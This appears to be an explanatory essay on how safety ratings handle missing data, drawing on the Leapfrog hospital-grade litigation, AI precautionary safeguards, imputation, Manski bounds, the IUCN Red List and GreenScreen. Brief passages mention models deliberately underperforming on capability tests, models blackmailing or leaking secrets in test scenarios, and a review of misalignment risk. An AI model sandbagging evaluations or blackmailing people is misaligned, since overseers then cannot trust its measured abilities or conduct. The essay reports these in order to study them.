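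The order covers only the five hospitals, according to Bloomberg Law's corrected report, *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (2026). Leapfrog had to withdraw the hospitals' last three rounds of grades and notify everyone who had paid to license the data. It also may not grade them by any similar method that fills in values for data they didn't provide, gives them different weights from participants or otherwise lowers their grade for not reporting. Read literally, this rules out filling the gaps with an average, because that assumes values, and leaving them out and rescaling, because that changes the weights. Leapfrog could still grade these hospitals using only measures that it has for every hospital, or give them no grade.

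### Leapfrog's defence

In her *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* (2026), Binder argued that the rule was unlikely to have changed the five hospitals' grades, and that the trial had ignored other evidence, from Leapfrog and Medicare, that the hospitals were harming patients. At the trial, Leapfrog's expert removed the four assigned scores, moved their weight to the other measures and found that the hospitals' grades stayed poor. The hospitals' expert gave them the average participant's score on all seven missing measures and reached a different conclusion. The judge found the evidence inconclusive.

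Leapfrog's expert left out the four missing measures, which has the same effect as assuming that the hospitals did as badly on them as on the rest. The hospitals' expert assumed that the hospitals had performed typically on those four. Each side picked the assumption that suited it, and neither calculation can show how the hospitals would really have scored.

The spring 2024 grades give Leapfrog some support. It was still filling three of the four gaps with averages then, and none of the five hospitals got better than a C, so they were evidently not excellent hospitals before the new rule. The claim that the rule hardly mattered is harder to accept. Binder had earlier predicted in writing that hospitals would find it a "very big deal" and would have a strong reason to take part in the survey, but the rule could give them that reason only if it could change their grades.

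The Leapfrog Group also notes that in spring 2025 more than 400 hospitals declined the survey and still got better grades than the five. Declining therefore didn't guarantee an F, but those 400 grades could still be wrong, since a hospital that deserved a B and got a C would be among them. In the same round, no hospital that answered the survey got an F and 902 of them earned an A, compared with two A grades among hospitals that were assigned low scores on the four measures.

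In Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*, Binder replies that rating organisations commonly fill in missing scores and that the expert panel agreed to the change by consensus, as such panels do, without a vote. She also objects more broadly on free speech grounds, arguing that if a hospital can sue over a grade it dislikes, a company could sue Moody's over a downgrade, and no published rating would be safe from a judge who disagrees with its method. Major news organisations have backed Leapfrog on this point, according to Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*.

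The free-speech argument is strongest for the letter grade itself, because how much weight hand hygiene should have relative to infections is a matter of judgement that courts are badly placed to decide. The argument is weaker for the statements accompanying the grade, because whether experts outside Leapfrog had peer-reviewed the method and whether declining the survey affected the grade are questions of fact. A grader would have a much stronger case for calling the same grade an opinion if it published "we gave this hospital the lowest score on four measures because it did not answer our survey" next to it.

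Participation rose from 73% to 79% after the change, so Leapfrog can also claim that the rule worked as intended. But participation was already rising before the new grades came out, from 64% in 2023, and hospitals may have joined for other reasons. The judge found no evidence that the penalty had made any hospital safer.

### The appeal and the hospitals without grades

On June 17, 2026, Middlebrooks denied Leapfrog's request that he reconsider his own ruling (Twenter, 2026). Leapfrog had argued that the grades are protected opinion, that the order required proof of "actual malice" (knowing or reckless falsehood) and that it was an unconstitutional restraint on future speech. Middlebrooks also postponed a dispute over $10.5 million in legal fees until Leapfrog's appeal is over. Some reports that month, including WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital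 safety grades*, gave the impression that Leapfrog had already lost that appeal.

The appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit. Leapfrog filed its notice of appeal at the end of April as a precaution. The notice, attached to the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026), was to take effect only once the judge had dealt with the pending request. The Leapfrog Group (2026) filed its opening brief on September 10. Under the timetable in the Eleventh Circuit's *Good Samaritan Medical Center, Inc., et al v. Leapfrog Group* (2026), the hospitals had until November 13 to respond and Leapfrog has until December 18 to reply, so the appeal is still pending in early December 2026.

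In the meantime, Leapfrog has gone further than the order requires. *Leapfrog Group's legal battle over hospital report cards* (Southwick, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the group stopped grading any hospital in the country that doesn't take part in its survey, because it wanted a single national method. Withholding a grade is a different rule with its own drawbacks. *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026) reports that Leapfrog graded 2,366 hospitals in November and listed another 447, about 16% of the total, as "Grade Not Assigned". Patients near those 447 hospitals have lost the information Leapfrog does have about the hospitals, including federal data on infections.

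Of the graded hospitals, 900 (38%) got an A. (Castro's figure of 32% is the share of all 2,813 hospitals.) Only three got an F. In spring 2025, every F had gone to a hospital that declined the survey. This could mean that the old Fs were a product of the penalty, or that the worst hospitals are the ones that don't answer. Leapfrog's lists aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Leapfrog's change of method hasn't ended its legal trouble. In November 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued Leapfrog and Binder in state court. The main allegation is that Leapfrog misled consumers by giving hospitals the lowest possible scores without supporting data (Gay, 2026, *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*). The state also alleges that Leapfrog falsely told patients that experts had peer-reviewed its grades (Mayer, 2026, *Florida AG sues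 Leapfrog, says misleading hospital safety grades influenced patients' care*). These allegations largely follow Middlebrooks's earlier findings, so the appeal could weaken them.

All of this depends on one state's consumer law, which doesn't determine what AI graders elsewhere may publish. The practical advice in Romano's email applies more widely. A grader who wants to penalise non-disclosure can publish a separate disclosure score, where a zero is accurate, and keep it out of the safety score. P would then have a 92.5 on four named hazards and 67% for disclosure, and buyers could decide for themselves how suspicious to be of the gap.

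### Treating a danger as present until someone rules it out

AI developers apply a version of the rule when choosing safeguards for their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy that make a model's weights harder to steal and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had clearly ruled out the need for these protections with every earlier model but could not do so for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was capable enough to need them, and it called the step precautionary and provisional.

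OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability. OpenAI defines that level partly by whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but switched on the matching safeguards anyway.

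Both companies had run tests with inconclusive results, so the hazard was undertested, and each developer acted as if the result had been bad. They avoided the main fault in Leapfrog's method by explaining publicly that they were making an assumption. A wrong assumption also does less harm here. If Claude Opus 4 was never dangerous in this way, some biologists were refused help unfairly and Anthropic spent money on unnecessary security. Unlike a score of zero, the safeguards also reduced the harm if the model was dangerous.

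A buyer can treat P in the same way. A company that knows nothing about P's capacity for cyber misuse could keep P away from its internal network and code until someone has tested for that capacity, without announcing that P failed.

The precaution also has weaknesses. The developer decides when it can no longer rule out a danger, and it has commercial reasons to decide late. Once the safeguards are on, the developer has less reason to find out whether the danger is real. A model can therefore stay in the "can't rule it out" category indefinitely, with nobody funding the difficult studies needed to settle it.

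OpenAI applied the rule again to GPT-5 in August 2025. In February 2026 it extended the rule to cybersecurity, treating the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. Anthropic's position is less clear-cut. Version 3.0 of its policy, a February 2026 rewrite, relies less on fixed thresholds that trigger fixed safeguards and more on regular risk reports, in which the company weighs all the evidence about its models. Anthropic can still assume the worst about a danger it hasn't ruled out, but that now depends more on its own judgement in each report.

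## Estimating the missing score from other results

System P scores 92.5 if its graders leave out cyber misuse and manipulation, and 61.7 if they count both as zero. Neither figure uses other systems' test results for those two hazards. Statisticians would normally try to use those results to fill in the missing scores, which is called imputation. The methods range from copying an average to fitting a single model to all the systems and tests.

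### From a peer average to a spread of scores

The simplest estimate of a missing score is the average score of similar systems. Suppose other chatbots of P's size and age average 70 on cyber misuse and 60 on manipulation. P's total is then 370 + 70 + 60 = 500, and its overall score is 83.3, a B, just below Q's 84.0.

P's letter grade is fairly secure. P keeps its B unless its average across the two hazards is more than 10 points worse than its peers' or at least 20 points better. But if P is even 3 points better than its peers, it overtakes Q.

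P may well be better than its peers, since it does well on everything its testers measured. Suppose the peers average 85 on P's four measured categories, where P averages 92.5. Regression takes this lead of 7.5 points into account. The grader looks at systems with complete results and works out how much a missing category's score tends to rise for each extra point on the measured ones. That rate is the slope:

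estimate = peers' average on the missing category + slope × P's lead on the measured ones

If the slope is 0, the measured scores don't affect the estimate, which is again the peer average. A slope of 1 gives P the same lead over the peer average in the missing category as it has in the measured ones. If scores are equally spread out in the measured and missing categories, the slope equals the correlation between the two sets of scores.

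| Slope | Cyber misuse | Manipulation | P's overall score | Against Q's 84.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 83.3 | Below |
| 0.2 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 83.8 | Below |
| 0.5 | 73.8 | 63.8 | 84.6 | Above |
| 0.8 | 76.0 | 66.0 | 85.3 | Above |

P overtakes Q once the slope passes about 0.27. The ranking therefore depends on how well results on one hazard predict results on another, which researchers can measure.

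Donald Rubin proposed multiple imputation because a single filled-in number looks more certain than it is. With this method, an evaluator fills each gap many times with values drawn at random from a plausible distribution, calculates the grade each time, and reports how much the grades vary. Suppose the estimates of 70 and 60 have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. P then gets a B in about 92% of the draws and a C in nearly all the rest, and it beats Q in about 39%. If P's errors on the two hazards tend to go in the same direction, the grades vary more.

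In their standard form, these methods can't correct for results missing not at random. If P's developer saw two scores of 35 and withheld them, P's real overall score is 73.3, but multiple imputation would produce estimates spread around the wrong number.

### Ranking language systems with gaps

Benchmarks for language software often have gaps because some tests are expensive to run or use private data. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, proposed a way to rank systems anyway, using only the order in which they finish on each task:

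1. Rank the systems that have a result on the task.
2. List every complete ranking that keeps this order and puts the untested systems somewhere in it. If A beat B and nobody tested C, there are three such rankings, with C first, second or last.
3. For each pair of systems, find the share of these rankings in which one beats the other. C beats A in one of the three and B in two.
4. Add up the shares over all tasks and rank the systems by their totals. (This is the Borda count, an old voting method.)

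A system that wasn't tested on a task ends up, on average, in the middle of the ranking for that task, however well or badly it does on the others. The method is therefore a version of the peer average that uses positions instead of scores. It has the same weakness, which is that a developer whose system would come last on a task gains by skipping it.

To check the method, Himmi and colleagues deleted results at random from real benchmarks and compared the new rankings with those from the complete data. With 5% to 40% of the results missing, their method's rankings stayed closer to the originals than rankings made by averaging the remaining scores. Across four collections of benchmarks, the two methods agreed on the best system in only 10% to 52% of trials.

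Randomly deleted scores are the easiest missing scores to estimate, though, so the trials are no evidence about how well estimation works when developers withhold scores because those scores are bad.

### Putting every system on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a more ambitious method to compare AI models that have taken different tests. They gave each model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is:

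score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. They estimated a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.77 for the older GPT-4o. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the models would score about 79% and 39%.

Once the researchers have estimated these numbers, they can predict a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, but the models and benchmarks overlapped enough to link the remaining pairs.

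The fit was good for such a simple formula, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. That figure comes from the same scores the researchers used to fit the formula, so I expect the formula to do somewhat worse on missing ones.

The exceptions followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. On a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model. They cite another analysis that found a second factor, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

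None of the 38 benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Cybench comes closest to a safety topic, but it measures hacking skill, so a high score would count against a model in a cyber misuse category. The success of the one-scale model is therefore evidence about capabilities, and safety scores may not behave the same way.

### Refusals of different harms tend to go together

The best case for estimating a missing safety score comes from tests of whether a system refuses harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench prompts, as run in HELM Safety, and estimated each model's tendency to refuse in each of seven areas of harm. Outside copyright, the correlations between areas were mostly between 0.65 and 0.85. Copyright correlated less with the other areas, at 0.34 to 0.64, probably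 because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training.

Correlations of 0.65 or more would put P above Q, if P's missing categories behaved like these. The estimates would still be rough. The typical error would be about half as large as if the grader gave every system the average score when the correlation is 0.85, and about three-quarters as large when it is 0.65. These correlations are between estimated tendencies, with some of the noise removed, so raw scores would probably correlate less.

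Stewart and colleagues also tested whether one tendency per model was enough. They hid a fifth of the responses at random and tried to predict them. Predictions were consistently better when each model had three tendencies, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and copyright. Separating direct requests from scenarios helped even after they removed copyright, which suggests that a category's score depends partly on how its prompts are written.

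Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, concluded more optimistically that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. They tested 61 model configurations from five companies on jailbreak prompts in ten languages and 18 harm categories. The strongest common factor in the results was about seven times as large as the next one, well above their threshold of three. On a second set of prompts, the ratio was only 3.3, which they call borderline.

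The 61 configurations are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they come from only 16 base models run at different settings. Jailbreaks also succeeded up to 28% of the time on some versions of xAI's Grok, compared with at most 12% for any other model family. That gap alone could produce much of the common factor.

Even a strong common factor doesn't make categories equally hard. In the same tests, the share of safe responses ranged from 86.5% for child abuse to 97.8% for requests for personal information. Leaving a category out amounts to filling the gap with the system's own average, which ignores these differences, whereas the peer average at least comes from the right category.

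Part of the agreement between categories may also come from the format of the tests. Yu and colleagues noticed that refusal rates in AIR-Bench look broadly similar across categories, and call this an artefact of benchmark design. If the tests in every category measure whether a model refuses a prompt, a model that refuses readily will do well in all of them.

### Different kinds of behaviour barely correlate

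The correlations mostly disappear when the tests measure different behaviours. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three safety benchmarks for AI agents on the same 18 models. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks, InjecAgent tests whether it follows instructions planted by an attacker, and R-Judge tests whether it can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, low enough to leave P below Q.

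The table shows four of the 18 models. The three safety scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The R-Judge column is the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, measures knowledge.

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 30% |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 77% |
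| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 50% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 28% |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst on R-Judge. GPT-4.1-nano had the best InjecAgent score but was in the bottom half on AgentHarm. A grader who had only one of the two scores for either model would have guessed the other badly.

Estimating a missing score from other results is less reliable when the sample is small. When Wang and colleagues had tested only seven models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, it was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A grader who fits a regression to seven other models could easily find a strong relationship where none exists.

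Li and colleagues found a similar result with 12 newer models and four agent benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. W is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the benchmarks and the safest on a third. InjecAgent adds little evidence because most of the models tied on it, but the reversals on the other three are large.

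Wang and colleagues found one strong correlation among the agent tests. After adjusting for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with results on a separate jailbreak test across 19 models, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. AgentHarm scores correlated at only 0.13 with whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios.

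So P's score on weapons may be a reasonable guide to cyber misuse, if both tests only ask for forbidden help. Manipulation is different because a system can manipulate its own user without being given a harmful request to refuse. None of these four studies reports a correlation for it. Using a slope of 0.75 for cyber misuse and 0 for manipulation would give P 84.3, a third of a point above Q. The grader can't tell which system is safer from a lead that small with errors this large.

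A better test of imputation would hide a whole hazard category for some systems and predict it from the rest. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with languages. On a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.94 in ordinary use and still scored 0.875 when they hid an entire language. Anyone with complete results for a few dozen systems could repeat this test with hazards, and a grader should do so before imputing scores.

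### When a system isn't capable of the harm

A capability test can sometimes justify an estimate better than a correlation can. If P can't find or exploit flaws in software, it can't do much for a skilled attacker, even if it never refuses a request. A grader could then rate the risk from cyber misuse as low based on a test such as Cybench. This works only for hazards that take skill, not for hateful messages or encouragement of self-harm, which almost any fluent chatbot can write.

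Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is a prominent recent example. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about it, lists the three threats the 186-page report covers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

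METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Its view supports a low rating for the risk in July 2026, but not a high score for how the models would behave if they were more capable, which is what many readers would take a safety grade to mean.

A rating based on inability also goes out of date quickly, because a new version of the model can be more capable, and so can the old version if someone gives it better tools. The rating also depends on the capability test, which can miss abilities if the testers use poor prompts or the model deliberately underperforms.

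A model can score well on some safety tests because it is incapable rather than well behaved. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but the second-lowest GPQA result of the 18 models, so it may have failed at some tasks that it was willing to do. However, low capability doesn't guarantee a good AgentHarm score, since Mistral-Nemo had the lowest GPQA result and one of the worse AgentHarm scores.

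Greater general knowledge doesn't reliably predict lower safety either. Among the first 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, the more knowledgeable ones tended to do worse in the scenarios about blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. Across 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16.

### Margins that widen when sources are few

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators are an example of how an index can show that some of its estimates rest on less evidence. They rate more than 200 economies on six aspects of government, such as the rule of law and control of corruption, by combining surveys and expert assessments from 35 sources. Each rating has a standard error, which measures its likely inaccuracy and is larger when there are fewer sources. If the sources are independent and equally good, an average of four sources has twice the standard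 error of an average of sixteen.

The World Bank says it has not extended the indicators to years before 1996 partly because it would have to drop several sources that started later. Dropping them would make the ratings less precise, and it would be hard to tell whether a country's score had changed because of its government or because of a lost source. An AI grade published every year has the same problem if a developer stops releasing one of its results.

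Graders could publish a margin of error, as the World Bank does, but P's should be much wider. Several of the World Bank's sources try to measure the same thing, so when one is missing, the others still contain information about it. P has no result for manipulation, and its privacy score measures a different hazard.

### Species that nobody has assessed

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, which classifies species by their risk of extinction. The IUCN labels a species "Data Deficient" when there is too little information to judge that risk. If these species were like the assessed ones, conservationists could estimate how many are threatened by assuming that the threatened share is the same in both groups.

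In *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened*, Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to estimate the extinction risk of 7,699 data-deficient species. Their model classed 85% of the amphibians as likely to be threatened, along with more than half of the species in many other groups, including mammals and reptiles. They concluded that data-deficient species as a group may be more threatened than species with enough data. One plausible reason is that a rare animal with a small range is both hard to study and easy to wipe out.

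Other predictions are lower. *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated* (2022) estimated that 29% of data-deficient reptiles were threatened, compared with 21% of assessed ones. The difference is in the same direction as in Borgelt and colleagues' predictions, but 29% is far below the "more than half" they predicted for reptiles. *Applying habitat and population-density models to land-cover time series* (2019) predicted that only 22% of data-deficient mammals were threatened.

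*Tracking the rising extinction risk of sharks and rays* (2021) found that adding predictions for data-deficient sharks and rays in the Northeast Atlantic and the Mediterranean barely changed the overall index, because these species had much the same traits as assessed ones. The paper warns against expecting the same result in less-studied regions.

Nobody can settle the disagreement until biologists assess the species themselves, but the predictions are a strong reason not to assume that unmeasured cases resemble measured ones on average. A model of this kind is trained on species whose status is known, so using it still requires assuming that a data-deficient frog faces the same risk as an assessed frog with a similar range and traits. If biologists lack data on the frog because it has almost died out, even the more pessimistic prediction could be too optimistic.

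A grader should therefore check how P differs from the systems used to calculate the averages of 70 and 60. Those systems all have results for cyber misuse and manipulation. If they mostly come from large developers with established safety teams, and P comes from a small developer without one, both estimates are probably too high. P would lose its B if they were too high by more than 10 points on average.

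## Giving a range, capping the grade or withholding it

The estimates of 70 for cyber misuse and 60 for manipulation could be wrong in either direction, and P's graders can't check them without test results. But the graders know that both scores lie between 0 and 100, so they can work out the lowest and highest overall scores P could have.

### Deriving the range

P's lowest possible overall score is 61.7, a D, which counts both missing categories as zero. Its highest is 95.0, an A, which counts both as 100 and brings its total to 570. Q's 84.0 is inside that range, so these results don't show which system is safer.

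The same steps work for any weighted average. Let W be the total weight of the measured categories and A their average, on a scale that runs from L to H:

lowest = W × A + (1 − W) × L

highest = W × A + (1 − W) × H

width = (1 − W) × (H − L)

The width of the range is the missing weight times the length of the scale. P is graded on a 100-point scale and a third of its weight is missing, so its range is 33.3 points wide. For the buyer who puts 30% on each of the two missing hazards, 60% of the weight is missing and P's range runs from 37.0 to 97.0. The trial version of AILuminate had no tests for six of its thirteen categories, which would make every range 46 points wide on a scale like P's.

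A wide range can still be enough to rank two systems. A system missing the same two categories as P and averaging 70 on the other four would have a range of 46.7 to 80.0, so it would rank below Q whatever it scored on the missing hazards.

The width formula no longer applies under the worst-category rule. P would range from 0 to 88, because the worst score could be zero if even one category is unmeasured.

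### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such ranges in 1989, for surveys in which some people don't answer. Suppose 80% of people answer a survey and half of those have a job. The share of the whole population with a job is 40% if none of the others has one and 60% if all of them do. The range is 20 points wide, which equals the share of people who didn't answer. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski calls this approach "agnostic" because it assumes nothing about why the answers are missing.

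This makes the range safe to use when results are missing not at random, a case standard imputation can't handle. Even if P's developer had withheld two scores of 35, the true overall score of 73.3 would be well inside the range.

More testing of the measured categories wouldn't narrow the range. A million extra prompts on self-harm would make that score more precise but provide no information about manipulation. Manski separates imprecise measurements from missing ones, and notes that a larger sample fixes only the imprecision.

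Graders who want a narrower range without new tests have to assume something about the missing scores. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". The table lists four assumptions about P's missing scores, from weakest to strongest.

| Assumption about each missing score | P's overall score | Grade |
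|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 100 | 61.7 to 95.0 | D to A |
| At least 40 | 75.0 to 95.0 | C to A |
| From 40 to 80 | 75.0 to 88.3 | C or B |
| Equal to P's average on the other four categories | 92.5 | A |

A minimum of 40 would be defensible if no comparable chatbot had ever scored lower on either hazard. It could still be wrong, because developers may not have published very low scores. Graders who leave out unmeasured hazards are making the assumption in the last row, which gives the most precise answer but is the hardest to defend.

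Partial test results can narrow the range with much weaker assumptions. Suppose the standard test for cyber misuse has 1,000 prompts, and an outside team runs 500 of them and gets 400 safe responses. P's score on the full test must then be between 40 and 90. A second team runs 600 of the prompts, including some that the first team ran, and gets 280 safe responses and 320 violations, so the score must be between 28 and 68. If P always responds to a given prompt the same way, both limits apply and the score is between 40 and 68. P's overall score is then between 68.3 and 89.7, which rules out an A even if manipulation could still be anything from 0 to 100.

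Manski also argues that weak assumptions give people who disagree something they can all accept. In the Leapfrog trial, each side's expert filled the hospitals' gaps with a different assumption and got a different grade. Manski calls such conflicting exact answers "dueling certitudes". P's developer and its harshest critic could both accept a range of 61.7 to 95.0, and then argue openly about whether 40 is a fair minimum.

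### How the Red List reports unknown species

The IUCN's Red List separates unknown risk from low risk, both for single species and in its totals. Assessors list a species as Least Concern only if they have evaluated it against the IUCN's criteria and it doesn't qualify for a more serious category. According to BirdLife's *Data Deficient Species*, a species is Data Deficient when the information about it is so uncertain that both Least Concern and Critically Endangered are plausible.

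That test is useful for graders too. P's missing score for cyber misuse could be anything, so that category is data deficient. P's overall grade isn't quite data deficient, because its four measured scores rule out an F.

For a whole group of species, IUCN (2016) defines three estimates of the share that is threatened, counting only species that aren't extinct:

- lower = threatened ÷ assessed
- best = threatened ÷ (assessed − data deficient)
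- upper = (threatened + data deficient) ÷ assessed

In 2021, Nicholas Dulvy and colleagues published a global assessment of 1,199 species of sharks, rays and their relatives the chimaeras, of which 391 were threatened and 155 were data deficient. The threatened share could therefore be anywhere from about 33% to 46%, depending on how many of the data-deficient species are threatened.

| Estimate | Calculation | Share threatened | What it assumes about the 155 species |
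|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 391 ÷ 1,199 | 32.6% | None is threatened |
| Best | 391 ÷ 1,044 | 37.5% | They are threatened as often as the others |
| Upper | 546 ÷ 1,199 | 45.5% | All are threatened |

The upper and lower estimates differ by 12.9 percentage points, which is exactly the share of species that are data deficient, as Manski's result implies. In late 2025 the IUCN was still using 37% as its headline figure for sharks and rays.

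The middle estimate depends on the same assumption as leaving P's gaps out, and IUCN (2024) states that assumption beside its chart. The label "best" may overstate the estimate's reliability, because data-deficient species are predicted to be more threatened on average. But readers who doubt the assumption can use the other two estimates.

A plain count doesn't offer that choice. GDA's *Actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500 las especies* (2026) gives a headline total of more than 49,500 threatened species. Like the lower estimate, such a total leaves out every data-deficient species that is in fact threatened.

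The range is narrow for well-studied groups. BirdLife lists only 40 of more than 11,000 bird species as data-deficient, so the upper and lower estimates differ by less than half a percentage point.

Assessors can also use the "data deficient" label too freely. *Prioritizing the reassessment of data-deficient species on the IUCN Red List* (Cazalis and Santini, 2023) reports that 14% of listed species have this label, in some cases because assessors didn't account properly for uncertainty. The IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) include a section on when not to use it. An AI grader could make the same mistake by writing "no result" for P's cyber misuse after two outside teams had narrowed the score to between 40 and 68.

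### How GreenScreen limits a score when data are missing

GreenScreen for Safer Chemicals, a method for rating how hazardous a substance is, limits the best score a substance can get when data are missing. The nonprofit Clean Production Action publishes it, and Washington State draws on the method's scoring of individual hazards when deciding which chemicals count as safer.

An assessor rates a substance on hazards such as cancer, skin irritation and persistence in the environment. Eighteen of these hazards count towards a score from Benchmark-1, the worst, to Benchmark-4, the best. The assessor first works out a preliminary score from the known hazards, then checks whether the data are complete enough to support it. The table summarises the rules in Clean Production Action's *GreenScreen Benchmark Data Requirements* (2018), which still apply.

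| Score | Advice | Hazards that need data | Gaps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-4 | Prefer | All 18 | None |
| Benchmark-3 | Use, with room for improvement | At least 15 | Hormonal (endocrine) activity; skin or respiratory sensitisation; one other, less severe human health hazard |
| Benchmark-2 | Use, but look for safer substitutes | At least 12 | The same, plus reproductive or developmental toxicity; skin or eye irritation; acute or chronic toxicity to water life |
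| Benchmark-1 | Avoid | As few as 1 | Any |

A substance without enough data for Benchmark-2 gets Benchmark-U, for "unspecified", unless its known hazards already put it in Benchmark-1, the worst score. One solid finding that it causes cancer is enough for Benchmark-1, because good results elsewhere can't offset it. The best score requires a complete set of results.

The rules depend on which data are missing as well as how many. If a substance is low on every measured hazard, missing data lower its score as follows. DG marks a score lowered by data gaps.

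| Missing data | Score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | Benchmark-4 | Not needed |
| Eye irritation | Benchmark-3DG | Benchmark-2 |
| Endocrine activity | Benchmark-3DG | Benchmark-1 |
| Endocrine activity and reproductive toxicity | Benchmark-2DG | Benchmark-1 |
| Cancer | Benchmark-U | Benchmark-1 |

Clean Production Action's *GreenScreen for Safer Chemicals Hazard Assessment Guidance* (2026) requires the report to include the last column, which gives the score the substance would get if the hazard in every gap were as high as possible. An assessor can leave a hazard out of this worst case only with strong expert grounds for ruling it out, much as P's graders would need good grounds for a minimum of 40. GreenScreen therefore combines a cap with the lower end of a range. The second and third rows have the same capped score, but their worst-case scores show that one gap is far more serious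 than the other.

Assessors can mark a hazard as a data gap (DG) only after they have searched for test data, results on similar chemicals and predictions from computer models. Until then, they leave the box blank.

A data gap that the grading rules permit may still matter to a particular buyer. For example, Clean Production Action says a substance can reach Benchmark-3 without data on skin irritation, but nobody should then choose it for a skin lotion.

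GreenScreen can also add new hazards without lowering every existing score. In April 2026 it added ozone depletion and global warming, which assessors report but which don't yet affect the benchmark. P and Q's graders could list loss of control in the same way until someone has a test for it.

### A cap for P

A minimum-data rule withholds a result when coverage is too low. Examples include Benchmark-U and Medicare's requirement of at least three groups of measures. Our World in Data's *Share of species threatened with extinction* (2026) gives figures only for groups in which biologists have assessed more than 80% of the known species.

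Suppose the graders of P and Q adopt two such rules:

1. A system with any unmeasured category can't get an A.
2. A system with coverage below 60% gets no grade.

P's measured scores average 92.5, which would be an A. Its 67% coverage is enough for a grade, but the first rule lowers that grade to a B. Q also gets a B, based on complete results, so P's missing results no longer put it ahead of Q.

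The capped B still assumes that P would average at least 55 on the two missing categories, because a B over all six takes 480 points. The cap makes the grade less generous, but P could earn less than a B, since its range goes down to a D.

The outcome also depends on how the graders measure coverage. P's coverage is 67% if they count every measured category equally, but 40% if they apply the earlier buyer's weights and 50% if they count only categories with at least 300 prompts. P would get no grade under either of the last two measures.

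The cap removes much of the reward for hiding a bad result. If graders leave missing scores out of the average, P's developer can turn a B into an A by withholding a 35 for cyber misuse. With the cap, P gets a B either way. Withholding the score raises the grade only if the score is below 30, because publishing it would then pull the average under 80. To get an A, the developer has to publish results for both missing categories.

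### Getting past the threshold with cheap tests

Easy tests can remove a cap on the grade, just as they can replace a zero. If P scored 95 on 24 mild prompts for each missing category, it would have 100% coverage and an overall score of 93.3, an A.

Thresholds make this more tempting, because one small test can decide whether a system gets a grade. A system with results in three of six categories has 50% coverage and no grade, but a fourth result, however shallow, brings it to 67%. A developer with a say over the taxonomy could raise coverage without a new test. If it split two of the three tested categories in half, the system would have results in five of eight, or 63%.

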